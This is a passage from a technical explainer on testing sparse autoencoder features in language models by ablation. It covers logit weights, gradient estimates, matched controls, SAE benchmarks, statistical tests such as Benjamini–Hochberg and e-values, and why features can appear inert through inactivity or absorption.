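Ablating feature i should change the logit of token v by about −f_i w_iv, where f_i is the feature's activation and w_iv is its weight on that logit. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit weights so that their median is zero, which doesn't affect the probabilities. For an SAE that reads the residual stream directly, the formula for these weights doesn't include W_down, the MLP's output matrix.

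For example, if a feature's direction d_i is (0.6, 0.8) and the matrices after it multiply out to a matrix with rows (2, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 0.5), the logit weights for a three-token vocabulary are (2, 0, −0.2). If the feature's activation is 3, ablating it should change the three logits by −6, 0 and +0.6.

For the Arabic-script feature, most tokens in the vocabulary have weights near zero, while a small, separate cluster with much higher weights consists of Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. Bricken and colleagues found a matching feature in a second model trained from a different random start. It had the same outlying cluster, but the weights near zero had little in common between the two models. They suspect that those weights are interference between features that share neurons. A list of a feature's top tokens is therefore informative if their weights are well above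 the rest, but otherwise may be mostly noise.

Bricken and colleagues give three reasons why logit weights could overstate how much the model uses a feature. First, the weights may be too small to make an appreciable difference, even when multiplied by the activation. Second, the feature may be active only where other features make its favoured tokens extremely unlikely. If a token's logit is 20 below the leading token's, for instance, raising it by 4 still leaves the token with a probability of around one in ten million. Third, the fixed scaling factors may approximate layer normalisation poorly. Their ablations agreed with the logit weights, so they concluded that none of these problems arose in practice.

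Their model was an easy case because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after its neurons. In a deeper model, the same formula covers only the direct path from the SAE's layer to the output. A feature in layer 12 also changes the input to the attention and neurons of layer 13, which may then add something quite different to the residual stream. The direct path from a token's vector also affects only the prediction made at that token. Effects on later predictions go through attention, so the logit weights omit them. For example, a feature for a person's name can affect an answer ten tokens later even if none of its logit weights are informative. Weak or unreadable logit weights are therefore poor evidence that a feature does nothing, especially in the early and middle layers.

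### The gradient estimate

A gradient estimate includes the paths through later layers but does not require a separate run for each feature. The gradient g of a measure is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the activation vector, that give how fast the measure changes as that entry increases. For a small change to the vector, the measure changes by approximately the dot product of g and the change. Ablation changes the vector by −f_i d_i, which gives the estimate

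effect ≈ −f_i (g · d_i)

that is, minus the activation times the gradient along the decoder direction. In the earlier example with x = (3, 1) and a linear logit, g is (1, −1) and the estimate for feature 1 is −2, which is exact. To estimate the effect of ablating the feature on a whole text, the researcher adds up the estimates for every token where it is active. Templeton and colleagues leave out the minus sign and call the result an attribution, since it estimates what the feature contributes.

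The estimate needs one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, to cover every feature on every token. Ablating features individually takes one run for each active feature on each token, so a 20-token prompt with 300 active features per token would need 6,000 runs. However, each measure needs its own backward pass. Separate estimates for the log-likelihoods of 100 different tokens need 100 backward passes, although an estimate for their sum needs only one.

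The gradient estimate is poor when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the average slope over the whole change. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.999, and removing a feature lowers its log-odds by 7. The probability falls to about 0.48, a true effect of −0.52. But the slope at 0.999 is only about 0.001 per unit of log-odds, so the gradient estimate is −0.007. Measuring the effect in log-odds or as a logit difference avoids this particular error, which is a good reason to take gradients of those instead.

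The same flattening can happen inside the model, where changing the measure does not help. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change to the vector hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing a whole feature might change them a lot. Templeton and colleagues suggest a refinement called AtP* that adjusts for this.

Templeton and colleagues compared attributions with measured ablation effects on two prompts, the one about Kobe Bryant and "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". Ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution, but only 0.12 with feature activation. On the Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th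 by activation and the California feature 97th. Two prompts are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues describe the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. They used attribution mainly to decide which features to ablate.

Guo and colleagues made a larger comparison, using more than 43,000 single-feature ablations across four models. The gradient estimate had the correct sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that changed the answer's log-probability. Its correlation with the size of the effect was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma 2 models.

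The gradient estimate got worse with larger changes. When steering by one maximum activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features selected by association. At five maximum activations, this share rose to between 65% and 74%. Zero ablation never removes more than the maximum activation on any one token, so it usually stays within the better range. Gradients are good enough to choose which features to ablate, but a number that readers will take as the measured effect should come from a true ablation.

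### Why discovery scores can miss the effect

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour with a discovery score, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer. In October 2026 Guo and colleagues proved that such scores do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose two features always have equal activations on natural text, but the later layers read only the second. Both features have the same correlation with the output, but only ablating the second changes the output. More natural text wouldn't help to tell them apart, because it never changes one feature without the other.

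The gradient supplies the missing information, but averaging it carelessly can lose most of the effect. Let s be the gradient along the decoder direction, g · d_i. Over many tokens, the average of the gradient estimate is

−mean(f × s) = −mean(f) × mean(s) − cov(f, s)

The covariance, cov(f, s), is positive when the activation tends to be high where the gradient is high. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, with activation 5, and the gradient is 2 on that token and 0 elsewhere. The mean effect is −(5 × 2)/1,000 = −0.01. The average activation is 0.005 and the average gradient is 0.002, so estimating the effect from these averages gives −(0.005 × 0.002) = −0.00001, which is a thousand times too small. The covariance accounts for nearly all of the effect because the output is sensitive to the feature only where the feature is active.

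In real models, for features selected by a discovery score, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 52% of cases in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in the two Gemma 2 models, and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Including it reversed the sign of the estimate in 4% to 26% of cases. Using each prompt's own gradient instead of an average over similar prompts reduced the error in predicting true ablations by 10% to 73%. The remedy is to multiply activation by gradient on each token before averaging. Steering by a fixed amount does not have this problem because the size of the edit doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero.

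Guo and colleagues also tested predictions from a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from the feature's presence on the prompt's final token. The predictions had the correct sign for only 17% to 35% of the ablations that had an effect, partly because the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive on the final token. Probes that averaged over the prompt largely avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

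On prompts not used to select the features, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient estimate had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient estimate's advantage over FDFI, a more elaborate discovery method, was too uncertain to separate from variation between tasks. A discovery score is still a reasonable way to find candidate features, but it can't replace measuring their effects by ablation.

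### Ablation sparsity and current benchmarks

The measures so far concern how large an effect is. In 2024 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced a measure of how widely it spreads, ablation sparsity, on the hypothesis that a natural feature should affect few outputs. The researchers ablated features of GPT-2 small one at a time and recorded the change in every token's logit, at the ablated position and later ones, over 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, which removes any constant shift. They then put all the changes into one long vector and calculated

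(L1/L2)²

where L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. The result works as an effective count of the affected logits. For changes of (3, 3, 0, 0), it is (6/√18)² = 2. Dividing by the length of the vector gives a fraction, here 50%.

Removing a feature scored 10% to 14%, while removing a single entry of the activation vector scored about 60%, close to the 64% expected of random numbers. This supports the idea that features have more focused effects than single entries do. But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so 10% is still about 5,000 tokens per position, far more than the short list of top tokens that people usually inspect. SAEs with more active features per token had sparser effects, until the trend reversed at 512 active features for a vector of 768 entries. Doubling every change leaves the score the same, so it doesn't measure the size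 of an effect. It also doesn't test whether the affected tokens fit the feature's label.

*SAEBench* (2025), the standard benchmark suite, includes several tests that intervene on features, but it scores a whole SAE and so can't validate an individual feature. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, and ablates the features most associated with the unwanted attribute. As *AbsTopK* (2025) explains, the score measures how far ablation raises the probe's accuracy toward that of a second probe trained directly on the desired concept. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the second probe reaches 0.90, it has closed half the gap. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether ablating the features for one class damages that class's probe more than the probes for other classes.

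SCR and TPP measure what a probe can read from the activations, so neither shows that the language model uses the features. More seriously, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the tests ablate 500 features, both scores decline as an SAE trains, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test ablated many features. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

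RAVEL, another test in the suite, does measure the model's output. It intervenes on features to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether related knowledge, such as the language spoken there, stays the same. The "cause" score measures how often the intended change occurs, and the "isolation" score measures how well the other attributes are preserved. The combined score was very stable in Chanin's repeated runs on one SAE, but the cause score varied enough that two SAEs tested once each would need to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model.

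SAEBench's unlearning test uses task accuracy. It sets features related to hazardous biology to negative values wherever they are active, which goes further than ablation. It then measures how far accuracy on biology questions can fall while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stays above 0.99.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) uses RAVEL alongside probing tests and reports cause and isolation scores of about 0.70 and 0.74 for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B. RAVEL can also distinguish between SAEs with similar next-token loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that SAEs trained end to end scored notably lower on RAVEL than other SAEs with comparable loss.

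## How to tell a real effect from chance

Removing almost any active feature disturbs the model slightly, so a 0.02 increase in loss means little until the researcher compares it with the effect of the same procedure on a control, something that shouldn't matter. The most convincing control resembles the feature in everything except the property under test.

### Random directions and other features

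The simplest control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the feature's contribution. This separates the effect of the feature's direction from the effect of disturbing the model by that amount. But almost any direction learned from real activations will disrupt the model more than a random one, even if the feature's label is wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular direction that the later layers use is typically about 1/√2,304, or 0.02.

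Other features from the same SAE are a better control, because their directions also come from real activations. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares three runs on each sentence: one with the SAE attached and nothing ablated, one with a set of candidate features ablated, and one with an equally large set of random features ablated. On grammatical sentences, ablating the candidates must have no more effect than ablating the random features. This rules out the possibility that ablating the candidates just damages the model's general fluency.

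A random feature may be much weaker than the feature under test, in which case the comparison is partly between a large edit and a small one. It may also be inactive on the test texts. Ablating it then has exactly zero effect, which makes any active feature look important by comparison.

### Controls matched on strength and frequency

A matched control is another feature with about the same activation strength and frequency as the one being tested. To find one, the researcher records how often each feature is active and the average norm of its contribution when active, then picks features that are close on both. Similar strength makes the two ablations similar in size. Similar frequency matters because common features tend to carry different information from rare ones.

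*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used this kind of matching with TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models. From each of four SAEs, it took the 150 features whose activity was most strongly associated with a particular next token. It ablated each feature and compared the rise in loss where its token came next with the rise everywhere else. A feature counted as supported if the loss rose on its token and the difference was more than 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an average). Each feature had three controls with similar frequency and average activation but a different associated token. The test measured the controls' effects on the original feature's token.

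Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, ablation supported 45%, compared with 0.5% of the controls. About 2.5% of features with no specific effect should exceed 1.96 standard errors by chance. The control rate is lower than that because it combines the three controls by majority. With only the first control, it was 2%, close to the rate expected by chance.

The other 55% of features may not all be failures. To check how sensitive the test was, the paper also ablated the gradient of each token's logit, a direction that ought to matter for the token. In the smaller model, the test detected 79% of these directions at one layer and 100% at the other. In the larger model, it detected only 55% and 7%, and at the 7% layer, ablating the direction usually hurt the token's predictions less than those for other tokens. A feature that failed the test in the larger model may therefore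 still matter.

### Shuffled models and partly random SAEs

Matched controls come from the same model and SAE as the feature, so they cannot reveal a fault that affects all features alike. To detect such a fault, the researcher has to change the model or the SAE and repeat the whole procedure.

Bricken and colleagues used a model with shuffled weights as a control, and could interpret little in it beyond single-token features. Shuffling keeps the values in a weight matrix but destroys their arrangement, so anything still found in the shuffled model comes from the text or the architecture, not from what the model learned. The same control can be applied to ablation by training an SAE on the shuffled model, labeling its features and counting how many have ablation effects that fit their labels.

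In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. They trained three kinds of partly random SAE, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first has a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values. The second has a frozen encoder, so random directions largely determine when each feature is active. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

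The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and their labels predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, which tests editing one fact about an entity while leaving others intact, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. SAEs with completely frozen parts did clearly worse, with about 0.6 for both explained variance and RAVEL. Still, random decoder directions were enough for a RAVEL score of about 0.6, so a good score is weak evidence about the individual features. RAVEL learns which features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, some combination will often work.

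The soft-frozen result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because a direction can rotate by about 37 degrees and still meet the cosine limit of 0.8. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it, far above the 0.02 typical of random vectors. These SAEs have therefore learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs. They did not ablate single features, so their results don't show how many features of a frozen SAE would pass a matched-control test. That would be worth testing for anyone who trains SAEs.

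Their experiment on artificial data gives another reason to match controls on frequency. The data contained 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare feature is more likely than a common one to be an artefact, so researchers should compare it with controls that are equally rare.

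### A survey of single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest ablation study with matched controls so far, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They surveyed 3.9 million features in six language models and three families of SAEs: GemmaScope (grouped with an older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope, and a set of BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK. They concentrated on single-token features, which are active on one word and its variants. It is clear which token's logit should fall when such a feature is ablated.

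The ablation tests used single-token features, which were found by comparing decoder directions with embeddings, the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens at its input. Each feature was zero-ablated, and the change in its own token's logit was averaged over the positions where the feature was active. The controls were random features from the same SAE, excluding single-token features, with an average activation within a factor of two of the tested feature's. A rank test compared the two groups in each layer. After correction for the number of tests, ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating controls in 178 of 208 layers. The weakest results came from GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-3-1B, where the difference was significant in only 9 of 26 layers.

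The direct damage to the logit grew with depth in the Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average effect was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. Early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance in later layers as late ablations did, but much of this difference may come from the number of layers included in the total. In a model with 26 layers, an ablation in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so the total will be larger even if each layer changes equally. Direct damage did not grow with depth in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average effect was largest in layer 1, at −1.83, and had shrunk to −0.28 by layer 29.

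Cho and colleagues also measured what they call recovery. They applied the model's output step directly to the edited vector in the middle of the network, a technique known as the logit lens, and ranked all tokens by the resulting logits. A feature counted as recovered if its token's average rank was at most twice its average rank before the ablation. By this measure, 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features recovered, as did 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma 2 models.

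"Recovery" is measured in the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer runs, so it shows that the rest of the vector still promotes the token, not that later layers repair the damage. The measure is also coarse, since a fall from rank 10 to rank 19 counts as full recovery. Almost 98% of LlamaScope features on Llama-3.1-8B "recovered" even though they had by far the largest typical drop in the logit, with a median of −0.37, so recovery does not mean that these features do nothing.

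The controls are the study's main weakness. Cho and colleagues matched them on strength but not on frequency, and the controls had almost no effect on the tokens in question, with medians between 0 and −0.0012. They are a weak comparison because a feature unrelated to a token will seldom change that token's logit, and some controls may not have been active at the measured positions. The result shows that single-token features affect their own token more than unrelated features do, but not that they affect it more than other features pointing in a similar direction would.

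In a supplementary test, Cho and colleagues chose new controls whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding. Ablating single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine layers, but the gap narrowed. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average effects were −1.91 for the features and −1.32 for the controls, so roughly two thirds of the effect may come from having a decoder direction close to the token's embedding. Even these controls were much less closely aligned with the embedding than the features were, because there were almost no closer matches.

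The effect also depends on which SAE supplied the feature. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") changed that token's logit by −0.38 with a GemmaScope SAE and by −2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. The cause is unclear because most comparisons between SAE families mix differences in training data, number of features and training method. A browser should therefore attribute each effect to a particular SAE rather than to a concept in the model.

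### Testing one feature with paired differences

In this survey, a significant result for a layer means that its single-token features, as a group, had a larger effect than the controls. A feature browser has to show whether each individual feature has a real effect, which requires measuring that feature and its control repeatedly. It is best to measure both on the same texts. The table gives invented increases in loss for five texts.

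| Text | Feature ablated | Control ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average difference is 0.18. If the researcher treats the columns as two separate samples, its standard error is about 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance. Pairing the values by text reduces the standard error to 0.037, and the average difference is almost five times as large. The standard error falls because some texts are sensitive to any disturbance, and subtracting the control on the same text removes most of that variation.

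The sample size is the number of texts, not the number of tokens. Effects on neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, so treating each token as an independent measurement makes the standard error too small. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* switched from standard errors over tokens in its first run to standard errors over whole sequences in its second.

### Testing many features at once

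The usual summary of such a comparison is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the feature did no more than its control. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing all the features in an SAE with 16,384 of them would give about 819 significant results at this threshold, even if no feature did more than its control.

One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000003. This makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects. People searching a browser can usually tolerate a few mistakes in a long list, so it is more useful to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features reported as significant.

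The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

αk/m

where α is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It then reports the first k features. For example, with five p-values of 0.001, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60 and a rate of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is within its limit and the later ones are not, so the procedure reports three features. The second is among them, although it is above its own limit. Dividing the threshold by five would have left only the first. In the survey by Cho and colleagues, the same procedure at 5% means that about nine of the 178 significant layers could be false positives.

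The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain ways. SAE features may not satisfy this, because they are tested on the same texts, their directions overlap and, in a TopK SAE, only the k strongest features stay active on each token. Another correction works for any dependence, but with 1,000 features it divides every p-value threshold by about 7.5.

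Ordinary p-values also assume that the researcher fixed the number of texts in advance. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a feature with no real effect many chances to pass by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that researchers often monitor ablation experiments while they run, or steer them towards suspected failures, and then report a single estimate as if they had done neither.

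### E-values and Khera's sequential test

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026 workshop poster) addresses both problems with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true, so a large value is evidence against it.

An e-value is like the winnings from a bet. The null hypothesis here is that, on each new text, ablating the feature has at most an even chance of doing more damage than ablating its control. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 each time ablating the feature does more damage and by 0.5 each time it doesn't. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the stake does not grow on average, no matter when the researcher stops. Eight wins in a row bring the stake to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

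A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. A stake of 20 is therefore enough to reject a single null hypothesis at the 5% level. The researcher can check the stake after every text, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or collect more texts if the result is still unclear. Each text must be new, because reusing a text that raised the stake would be betting on a known result.

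For many features, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version of Benjamini–Hochberg called e-BH. With K features, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K/(αk)

e-BH then reports the top k features. With 1,000 features and a rate of 5%, K/α is 20,000. If only one feature is reported, its e-value must be at least 20,000, but if 100 are reported, each needs only 200. Reaching these thresholds in the betting example takes 25 and 14 wins in a row. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that e-BH is the same as applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the reciprocals of the e-values.

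The e-BH rule keeps the expected share of false positives at or below α, even when the features are dependent. If it reports k features, each has an e-value of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false positive adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all features with no effect. There are at most K such features, and the expected e-value of each is at most 1. Expected values add whether or not the features are dependent, so the expected sum is at most K and the expected false share is at most α.

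Khera builds a running e-value for each feature from paired ablations and applies e-BH across the candidates. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs with the false discovery rate set at 5%, and it found features in proportion to the size of their effects. Khera also tested it on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The procedure selected 6 of 89 candidates. The e-BH rule requires each of these to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task.

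These results are encouraging but small. The test made no false discoveries even though it allowed 5%, which suggests that it is cautious and may miss weaker features, so some of the other 83 candidates may still be useful. Khera's comparison method, Model-X knockoffs, selected none of the 89. It creates an artificial copy of each feature's activations with no link to the outcome, then checks whether the original predicts the outcome better than the copy. This tests for association rather than the effect of ablation, so the two methods don't measure the same thing. The version Khera used also assumes that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly because most of them are zero.

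### Held-out texts, sample size and effect size

None of these tests protects against choosing a feature and testing it on the same texts. If 1,000 features have no effect and the standard error of each measurement is 0.1, the largest measured effect will typically be a little over 0.3. The same feature's measured effect on new texts will be close to zero. Researchers should therefore find and label features on one set of texts and measure their effects on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used three sets, one to train the SAE, one to associate features with tokens and one to run the ablations.

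The sets should also contain different documents. In that study, 191 of the 600 selected features had too few examples of their token in the ablation texts. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article in the second set and never in the third. Testing on more of the same article would probably have produced impressive results for a token that hardly matters elsewhere. Counting the features without enough data as failures would have lowered the study's success rate from 45% to 31%, so a browser should mark such features as untested.

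The performance measure must be able to change when a feature is ablated. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined GPT-2 small on a copying task, where it was correct 99.5% of the time, and an arithmetic task, where it was never correct. Ablation cannot lower an accuracy of zero, so an unchanged arithmetic score would not show that an attention head's effect is specific to copying. The paper recommends a continuous measure, such as a logit difference, and matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. The feature and its controls should also share token positions where possible, because *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that the choice of positions can change the result of an ablation-based comparison between SAEs.

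The number of texts needed depends on how much the paired differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5 and the true average difference is 0.1, about 200 texts give an 80% chance of detecting it at a p-value threshold of 0.05. With 1,000 features and a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.005 if 100 features pass, which requires about 330 texts, and 0.00005 if only one passes, which requires about 600. These counts include only texts on which the feature is active, so for a feature that is active in one text in 50, the researcher has to search 10,000 to 30,000 texts.

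It is best to fix the measure, the controls and the threshold before looking at the results, as Bugaud recommends in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did so and committed to withdrawing its claim if the confidence interval included zero. But after a first run gave 46% for features and 7% for controls, it changed the ablation formula, the definition of a feature's token, the standard error and the matching. The changes are sensible and the paper lists them, but the final figures come from a procedure chosen after seeing results.

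With enough texts, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. In six of the seven main combinations of model and SAE that Cho and colleagues tested, the median effect of ablating a single-token feature on the token's logit was between −0.002 and −0.027. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the token's odds by less than 3%. Yet in five of those six combinations, the effect was significant in most layers. A useful entry for a feature therefore gives the size of the effect, its uncertainty, the number of texts and the effect of the controls, such as "loss rises by 0.30 on 200 held-out texts (95% interval 0.24 to 0.36); matched controls, 0.02".

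## What it means when ablation changes little

Sometimes ablating a feature with a convincing label hardly changes the output, even on texts that clearly contain the feature's concept. A feature is inert if the change is too small to measure. The model may not use the feature, but there are other explanations to rule out. The feature may have been inactive on those texts, a more specific feature may have taken its place, other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation, or the edit may have missed most of the places where the feature was active. Inactivity is worth checking first because the check takes only one run of the encoder.

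### The feature is inactive where its concept is present

Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, and researchers can easily pick one by mistake if they choose a feature by its decoder direction. They estimate a direction for the concept, for example by subtracting the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and then pick the SAE feature whose decoder direction is most similar. But the encoder determines when a feature is active, so a feature with a similar decoder direction may never be active on texts with the concept.

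In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal measured how often this happens in a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into vectors of 8 entries and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on these vectors, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal ablated the best-matching feature on inputs that contained only that concept.

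The matched feature was inert for 17 of the 22 concepts in the poor SAE and for 2 of 22 in the good one. The 17 were inactive on all 500 test inputs. Only one of them passes the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although Bal's abstract presents them as passing. The other 16 are bad matches. Bal's later rerun gives a fairer comparison because it counts only features that passed this test. Of these, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. The two in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999, so even an almost perfect match can be inert.

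All five features come from antipodal pairs, which are pairs of concepts that the model represents in opposite directions. Suppose concept A is (1, 0), concept B is (−1, 0), and an SAE feature has the direction (1, 0) and an encoder that reads the first entry. When A is present, the feature's activation is 1. When B is present, the encoder computes −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The feature's cosine similarity with B is −1, but Bal's matching ignores the sign, as is common, and so treats the feature as a perfect match for B.

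Such a feature can still be good for steering. Subtracting its direction moves the activation vector towards B, even though the encoder never activates the feature for B. In the five antipodal cases, steering changed the output for the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the average output for other concepts, while ablation changed nothing. Successful steering is therefore no evidence that a feature is active when its concept is present.

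Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single feature for each shared line. But a search that keeps only the closest match would miss a second feature that points the opposite way and is active for B. A negative cosine similarity means the match is antipodal, and the next step is then to repeat the search with positive similarities only.

In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive pre-activation can also be inactive because k other features have larger ones. Bal attributes most of the 17 inert matches in the poor SAE to this. One feature in the rerun was so close to the cutoff that it counted as inert on Windows but not on Linux, because the two versions of the software round differently. If a feature's pre-activation is positive but just below the cutoff, the researcher should ablate the features that made the top k instead, since they may carry the concept.

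Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, the audit used eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. Only 7 of the 83 best matches reached even a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 was inert. One in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is in real models. The audit read activations only on each prompt's final token, so it would count a feature that is active only on an earlier word as inert.

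### A more specific feature has taken over

A feature may be active on most examples of its concept but inactive on a particular group of them. *A is for Absorption* describes a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A second feature, active on variants of "short", supplies the first-letter information instead. The paper calls this effect "feature absorption".

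The sparsity penalty causes absorption. The activation vector for "short" contains both the "starts with S" direction and a direction for the word itself. A single feature that combines the two directions can rebuild the vector with less total activation than two separate features, so the SAE learns to keep the general S feature inactive on this word. In the paper's toy experiment, an SAE recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

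To find the feature that had taken over from the S feature, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict a token's first letter from the activation vector. They then found tokens on which the probe was right but the S feature was inactive, and ablated the features active on those tokens. For "short", they measured how each ablation changed the logit of the correct first letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

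The "short" feature also carries other information about the word, which could have caused the effect. The researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from the feature's decoder direction and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the first-letter part had caused it. This check is worth repeating whenever a specific feature seems to have absorbed a general one.

The paper found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one feature has a much larger effect than all the others. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the final token, so ablating features on the original word has little effect.

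*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench's later version avoids this limit by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe instead of ablating the feature. According to *AbsTopK*, a feature counts as absorbing the concept if its cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025 and it accounts for at least 0.4 of the projection onto the probe's direction. This method works in any layer, but it shows only where the SAE has put the information, not whether the model uses it. Ablation is better for validating a feature in the layers where it works.

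Absorption can also be partial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that when a general and a specific feature are both active, the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. Ablating the general feature then has some effect, but less on examples where the specific feature is strong. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features so that the smaller groups must work without the larger ones. This reduces complete absorption, but they still show partial absorption.

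A general feature can replace specific ones too, so that a feature for apples is inactive because a feature for fruit has taken over. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when this is the cheaper description. If k specific concepts are present and each differs from the general one by an amount α, the general feature wins once the sparsity penalty exceeds

α²k/(k − 1)

Using one feature instead of k removes k − 1 penalties but adds a squared error of kα². The formula gives the penalty at which these are equal, which is 0.5 for two concepts and α = 0.5.

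Someone choosing between SAEs can use artificial data to compare how often their features miss a concept that is present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides 16,384 known concepts, 10,880 of them in hierarchies, and measures how often each SAE feature is active when its best-matching concept is present.

### Other parts of the model make up for the loss

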